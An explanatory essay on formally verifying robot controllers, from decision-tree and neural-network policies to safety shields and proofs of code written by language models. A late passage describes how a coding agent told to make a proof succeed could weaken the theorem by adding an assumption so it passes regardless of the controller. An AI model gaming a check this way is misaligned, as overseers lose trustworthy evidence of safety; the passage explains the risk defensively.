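The distance formula is too strict for other robots. A robot that helps someone out of bed has to touch them, which violates the formula. Its safety depends on how hard it presses, but the ground-robot model has no variable for force. The formula also treats a bump at 1 cm/s and a crash at 1 m/s as the same failure.

A developer can add some of these requirements to the model. A limit on deceleration protects the load, and a deadline for leaving a doorway keeps the exit clear. But the requirements can conflict. The robot in the doorway may be unable to meet its deadline without moving while people are close to it, and someone has to decide in advance which is worse. The requirement to deliver the right medicine is harder to express, because it depends on a prescription that the equations of motion don't contain.

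### Who checks the specification?

KeYmaera X can't detect that a requirement is missing, whether a person or a language model wrote the specification. Usually only people who know the application can. The developers of ACAS X objected that the first comparison treated every piece of advice as final. Jeannin and colleagues then added the "safeable" criterion. In the SAMS project, the certification authority reviewed the braking formula that Isabelle had not checked.

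Experts miss errors in specifications. Two of the 16 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in verified server software were in the specifications, and some mistakes in the specifications of verified C code went unnoticed for years. Neither example involved robots. A robot's specification also contains assumptions about people, such as how fast they walk and react, which a programmer is not well qualified to judge.

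Supporters of formal methods can reply that informal requirements have the same gaps, but they are harder to see. Mitsch and colleagues make a similar point about the requirement that "a robot should not collide with obstacles", which leaves open whether a slow bump counts, or whether a collision is acceptable when the alternative is worse. Anyone who writes the requirement as a formula has to settle these questions, so other people can see the answers and dispute them.

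Writing the formula down only helps if someone explains it to the people it affects. A forklift driver who reads "proved safe" on a data sheet can't tell what the proof assumes. If the developer explains that the proof allows the driver 1 second to react, the driver can answer that reacting takes 1.5 seconds with a raised load. At 3 m/s, the extra half second means the robot has to leave another 1.5 m of clearance.

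## What do safety proofs of machine-written control programs rest on?

The person who chose the rule that stops the corridor robot at 5.5 cm can explain it. Many control programs now come from machine learning or from language models that write code, and a robot may run such a program before anyone has read it. Safety proofs of these programs rest on the same assumptions about motion, sensing and software as proofs of programs written by people. If a language model also writes the specification, someone has to check the specification too.

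### Why short programs are easier to verify

A learned policy is usually a neural network, but it can also be a decision tree, a set of nested questions such as "is the obstacle closer than 5.5 cm?". Every path through the questions ends in an action. A tree with 31 nodes has 15 questions and 16 endings, so a computer can list every path and write it as a few inequalities. If the equations of motion are also linear, the question of whether the robot can get from a safe state to an unsafe one becomes a formula that a solver such as Z3 can decide.

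Neural networks also have branches. In the common ReLU type, each neuron either passes its input on or outputs zero, so a network with 270 neurons has up to 2²⁷⁰ combinations, a number with 82 digits. Calling a policy "verifiable" therefore mostly means that it is small enough to check. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) compared a decision tree with a neural network on the video game Pong, calculating how far each of five game states could change before the policy chose a different action. For a tree with 769 nodes, this took less than 3 seconds per state. For the neural network, it took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the states, and the fifth calculation had not finished after an hour.

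Good decision trees are hard to train directly. Bastani and colleagues' method, VIPER, trains a tree to copy the choices of a trained neural network, giving more weight to states where a wrong action would hurt performance more. An older method that weighted all states equally needed a tree with 7,967 nodes to play Pong perfectly, about ten times as many as VIPER needed.

### A proof that a program never loses a game

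Bastani and colleagues had no equations for Pong, so they couldn't prove that their tree never loses at it. They wrote a simpler version of the game, in which a ball bounces without friction in a box 30 units wide and 20 high, and a program moves an 8-unit paddle along the bottom. The ball's vertical speed is between 1 and 2 units per step. The program reads the ball's exact position and velocity and the paddle's exact position.

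The proof that a tree with 31 nodes never misses the ball works like this:

1. Assume that the ball is in the upper half of the box and moving down.
2. At 1 unit per step or faster, it needs at most 20 steps to reach the bottom and 20 to return to the top, so 40 steps are enough to consider.
3. For each step, write down the next state for every combination of a path through the tree and a possible bounce. All these formulas are linear.
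4. Ask Z3 for a starting state from which the paddle fails to send the ball back up.

If no such state exists, the ball always returns to the upper half and the same argument applies again, so the program never loses. This is induction, as in the corridor proof, except that the condition has to hold again within 40 steps instead of after every cycle.

The tree had played perfectly in tests, but Z3 found a counterexample. When the ball started near the edge of the box, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. Bastani and colleagues found two repairs. One adds a question at the top of the tree that leads to a safer action in such cases, and the other makes the paddle 9 units long. With either repair, Z3 proved in under 5 seconds that no counterexample remained.

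Lengthening the paddle changes the plant but leaves the program's mistake in place. The equivalent for a robot would be specifying stronger brakes in the model. The proof would then succeed immediately, but the robot would be safe only if someone also fitted them to the real robot.

### What the early proofs assumed

Bastani and colleagues also studied cart-pole, a standard problem in which a cart moves back and forth to keep a pole upright. They proved that the pole stays up for the first 10 steps, although their test runs lasted 200, and the proof used a linear approximation of the true equations.

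Zhu, Magill and colleagues removed the time limit in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Their method searches for a simple program that behaves similarly to a given neural network, and for an invariant that proves the program safe. For an upright pendulum with angle η and angular speed ω, it found the program −12.05η − 5.87ω. The network stays in control as long as the model predicts that the network's next action will preserve the invariant. Otherwise, the simple program takes over for that step. Researchers call this safeguard a shield.

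Zhu and colleagues tested 15 simulated systems and ran each one 1,000 times for 5,000 steps. The networks alone violated the safety condition in eight of the systems, and the shields prevented every violation. In one pendulum test, the network alone failed in 60 runs, and the shield intervened only 65 times in 5 million decisions.

In *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020) also protected the network during training, when it still makes many mistakes. Their method, REVEL, repeatedly replaces the shield with a better one as the network improves. Two ordinary training methods each violated the safety conditions in 8 of 10 simulated tasks. One of them, although designed for safe learning, averaged 9,906 violations per training run on a pendulum.

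| Proof | Property | Motion assumed | Input assumed | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER, simplified Pong | The paddle never misses the ball | Linear motion and perfect bounces | Exact positions and speeds | None |
| VIPER, cart-pole | The pole stays up for 10 steps | A linear approximation | Exact state | None |
| Zhu and colleagues | The system never reaches an unsafe state | Steps of 0.01 seconds, with bounded disturbances | Exact state | None |
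| REVEL | The system avoids unsafe states for a limited time | Hand-built linear bounds on the motion | Exact state | None |

Zhu and colleagues calculated the steps with Euler's method, which also caused the impossible crashes in the highway simulator. A proof based on these steps can be slightly wrong about where a system ends up, and a simulation with the same steps wouldn't reveal the error. REVEL's models are better in this respect. Where the equations contain a sine, for example, Anderson and colleagues bounded the curve above and below with straight lines, so the model contains the true values. They still had to build each model by hand, and they warn that users who specify the surroundings or the safety property badly may feel safer than they are.

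Bastani and colleagues consider it reasonable to limit controllers for safety-critical systems to exact state inputs, because most proofs need a model in terms of positions and speeds anyway. That is a good reason to design a controller this way, but a robot with a camera still has to get those positions and speeds from its images.

### Restricting a learner to permitted actions

A learned controller doesn't need a new proof about the motion if it stays within the limits of a model already proved safe in dL. One way to ensure this is justified speculative control, which Fulton and Platzer (2018) introduced in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*. Before each decision, the computer uses the ModelPlex controller monitor to remove all actions the model doesn't permit, and the learner chooses from the rest.

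Suppose a car's network assigns a probability of 50% to accelerating, 40% to keeping its speed and 10% to braking, and the monitor forbids accelerating. VeriPhy's sandbox would discard the network's choice and brake. Under justified speculative control, as Prebet and colleagues explain, the car would keep its speed, because that is the most probable action the monitor permits.

Fulton and Platzer proved that their restricted learner stays safe during and after training if the model describes its surroundings accurately. They tested it on a simulated car that follows another, starting from 12,848 states in which a crash was avoidable. After the longest training, an unrestricted learner crashed from 10,492 of these states and the restricted learner from none. However, the restricted learner fell too far behind the other car in 12,375 cases (96%) and drove as intended in only 473. The unrestricted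 learner drove as intended in 72. The restriction therefore improved both safety and driving, but the theorem guarantees only safety.

A second monitor checks whether the latest motion fits the model. If it doesn't, the learner may choose any action, including those the controller monitor forbids. The reasoning is that the proof no longer supports the list of permitted actions, and the robot may need a different action to recover. But a robot with weak brakes would then be free to accelerate. Braking is usually the better response for a wheeled robot, even if no theorem covers it.

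Fulton and Platzer simulated such a mismatch by moving the cars slightly closer together with a probability of 5%. The restricted learner then crashed from 5 starting states and the unrestricted one from 10,561. This is encouraging, but the disturbance was small and the learner received the exact state. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) likewise describes the method as working on symbolic states (numbers such as position and speed), not images. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) builds on the method and also covers a train whose controller can choose any acceleration in a continuous range.

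### Proving that a network always complies

The alternative is to prove before the robot runs that the network never chooses a forbidden action. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, call their method VerSAILLE. It takes the invariant and the controller monitor from a dL proof and asks a verification tool to show that

invariant → controller monitor

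is true for every input to the network. If it is, the original safety theorem also holds with the network in place of the control program, for a drive of any length.

For the corridor robot, the network would receive the distance d and output a speed v⁺. This speed must be 0 when d is below 5.5 cm and between 0 and 25 cm/s otherwise. Suppose the network computes 2.5(d − 5), cut off at 0 and 25. At 5.4 cm it outputs 1 cm/s. That speed would be safe, but the cautious model doesn't allow it, so the proof fails. A network that computes 2.5(d − 5.5) with the same cutoffs meets the requirement at every distance and can run without a controller monitor.

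Realistic monitors are harder to check because they contain products of variables, such as the square of the speed, and many nested conditions. Most network verifiers accept only linear formulas. Teuber and colleagues' tool, NCubeV, encloses the curved boundaries between straight lines, divides the inputs into regions, and passes each region to an existing verifier. If the verifier finds a possible counterexample, NCubeV checks it against the original formula. This check is practical because a ReLU network is linear in a small region around any counterexample, so the solver doesn't have to handle every neuron.

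Teuber and colleagues applied the method to neural networks that give vertical advice to pilots, using Jeannin and colleagues' safe regions for ACAS X. Each network has 270 neurons. They assumed that the intruder flies level and considered eight previous advisories. When the previous advisory was "do not climb" or "do not descend", the networks' advice was safe throughout the range they checked, apart from "clear of conflict" messages, which they excluded. For each of the other six, NCubeV found between 5,259 and 49,428 regions with unsafe advice. In one case, a network tells the pilot to climb and then to descend, and a near collision follows 6 seconds later. A less complete search with climbing or descending intruders found unsafe advice even after "do not climb" and "do not descend".

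Both methods apply a theorem about the model to the controller, so any mistakes in the model carry over too. A robot whose neural network passed every check could still hit an obstacle if its brakes were weaker than modelled. A learned controller may even make such a mistake more dangerous, because training that rewards speed can push it to use all the room the model permits, whereas a person might leave some to spare. In one of Anderson and colleagues' tests, the car trained with REVEL closed the gap to the car ahead faster and slowed down later than one with a fixed shield. An offline proof can't detect weak brakes, so the robot still needs a plant monitor.

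A network with 270 neurons is tiny compared with the vision-language-action models that now control many robot arms. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) describes these models as far too large for existing verifiers. Its method, FEARL, adds a small safety module to the large controller and verifies only that module. An indoor navigation policy built this way worked on a physical Stretch robot without retraining. The proof covers large regions of the module's possible inputs, but it doesn't show that the inputs describe the room correctly.

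### What formal checks on generated robot code cover

Language models can also write the control program as ordinary code. According to *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), poor spatial perception held earlier models back, but current coding agents reason well about space. Some have even worked out how to use another arm's camera to see more. The code usually calls ready-made skills:

```
cup = detect("cup")
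move_to(cup)
grasp(cup)
move_to(shelf)
release()
```

A formal check can prove that no path through such a program reaches "grasp" before "detect", but it normally assumes that each skill works correctly. If "detect" returns the position of a vase by mistake, the robot puts the vase on the shelf, even though the calls ran in the right order. If each of the five calls works 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole program succeeds in only 77% of runs.

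Several recent systems check programs or plans at this level:

- Chen (2025), in *An LLM-powered Natural-to-Robotic Language Translation Framework with Correctness Guarantees*, has language models write programs in a special language for robot skills. The language leaves out the details of control, which makes the programs easier to verify but puts those details outside the check.
- *INPROVF* (2025) deals with robots whose surroundings violate an assumption. A language model proposes new skills, and a formal tool checks whether the robot could complete its task with them. This shows that the skills would help if they worked as described.
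- *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) checks a command before the robot acts on it and attaches safety constraints to the tasks it allows. The evaluation used 230 commands, 30 simulated scenarios and a physical robot.

Other systems check the result without a proof. *VerifyLLM* (2025) uses a language model a second time to look for missing, unnecessary or misplaced actions, usually with five neighbouring actions on each side as context. *Test-Driven Agentic Framework for Reliable Robot Controller* (2026) uses one language model to write the controller and another to improve it until it passes a set of tests. Running the whole controller in a simulator can expose a bad grasp, which a proof about the order of actions can't, but such tests cover only the situations someone thought to test.

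### When one model writes the code and the specification

In *Towards Reliable Code-as-Policies* (2025), a language model writes both the code and its specification, and a solver checks one against the other. The check catches mistakes such as leaving out the command to open the gripper, but it can't catch a misunderstanding that affects both the code and the specification.

Suppose a robot must stay half a metre away from people, and its software measures distances in centimetres. A language model may mistakenly write 0.5 in both the code and the specification. The solver then proves that the robot stays half a centimetre away. If a person had written 50 in the specification, the proof would have failed and exposed the mistake.

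A separate specification helps more when it is written independently of the code. Suppose a language model misreads 10% of instructions when writing the code, and a person independently misreads 10% when writing the specification. Both are wrong in 1% of cases, and even then the check will fail and expose the error unless their mistakes are compatible. If the code and the specification come from the same reading, the check may pass in all of the 10% of cases where that reading is wrong. Having a second language model write the specification helps less if both models tend to misread the same ambiguous sentences.

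Language models can also write the equations of motion, a use studied in *Can Large Language Models Autoformalize Kinematics?* (2025). KeYmaera X can reject a model with a syntax error, but it can't determine whether the real robot brakes at 1 m/s² or 10 m/s².

### Do cheaper proofs leave less unverified?

The proofs themselves are becoming much cheaper. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2026) connects GPT-5 to KeYmaera X. GPT-5 proposes proof steps, KeYmaera X tries them, and GPT-5 summarizes what went wrong before trying again. Together they proved all five of the paper's difficult case studies, including a train with air brakes, for at most $24 each in model fees. KeYmaera X's own automation solved none of them, and one had taken an expert three days. KeYmaera X checks every step, so a wrong suggestion from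 GPT-5 only wastes time.

One of the five proofs, about managing a forest, shows what can remain unverified even when proofs are easy to produce. A forest department has to keep predators and prey above minimum numbers, and can add animals only at unpredictable times. In the proof, it adds exactly enough to reach a balance at which neither population changes. The theorem allows the minimum numbers to equal this balance. In the model, however, populations that miss the balance even slightly rise and fall around it forever, so they would keep dropping below the minimum. The proof is correct, but it again assumes perfect sensors, so a department that miscounts by even one animal can't rely on it. A person still has to notice this assumption and ask for a model that allows for counting errors.

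Cheaper proofs can reduce the unverified part if developers use the savings to prove more. They could include weak brakes, sensor errors and moving obstacles in one model, which earlier work often treated separately. They could also break a controller on purpose and try the proof again, which reveals many proofs that succeed for the wrong reason. Twenty such attempts would cost at most $480 at Kabra and colleagues' limit. A failed attempt shows little, because the language model may not have found the proof. Developers would still need to test the brakes on a wet floor, and the extra models would need more measurements.

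A coding agent told to make a proof succeed could also change the theorem instead of the program. For example, it could add the assumption d ≥ 0 to the corridor robot's plant model, and the proof would then succeed whatever the controller did. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026), which describes instructions for language models that verify code with the tool Verus, therefore includes a rule against weakening a specification to hide a defect. A language model may not follow such a rule, so it is safer to keep the plant model and the postcondition in a file that the agent can't edit.

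That isn't possible when the agent's job includes finding the assumptions. In a second experiment, Kabra and colleagues removed some of the initial conditions from their case studies and had the language model propose them, along with rules for the controller. This worked in four of the five case studies. KeYmaera X confirmed that the resulting controllers never violate the postcondition or get stuck, but only from starting states that satisfy the proposed conditions. Someone who knows the real system has to judge whether it will ever start in such a state.
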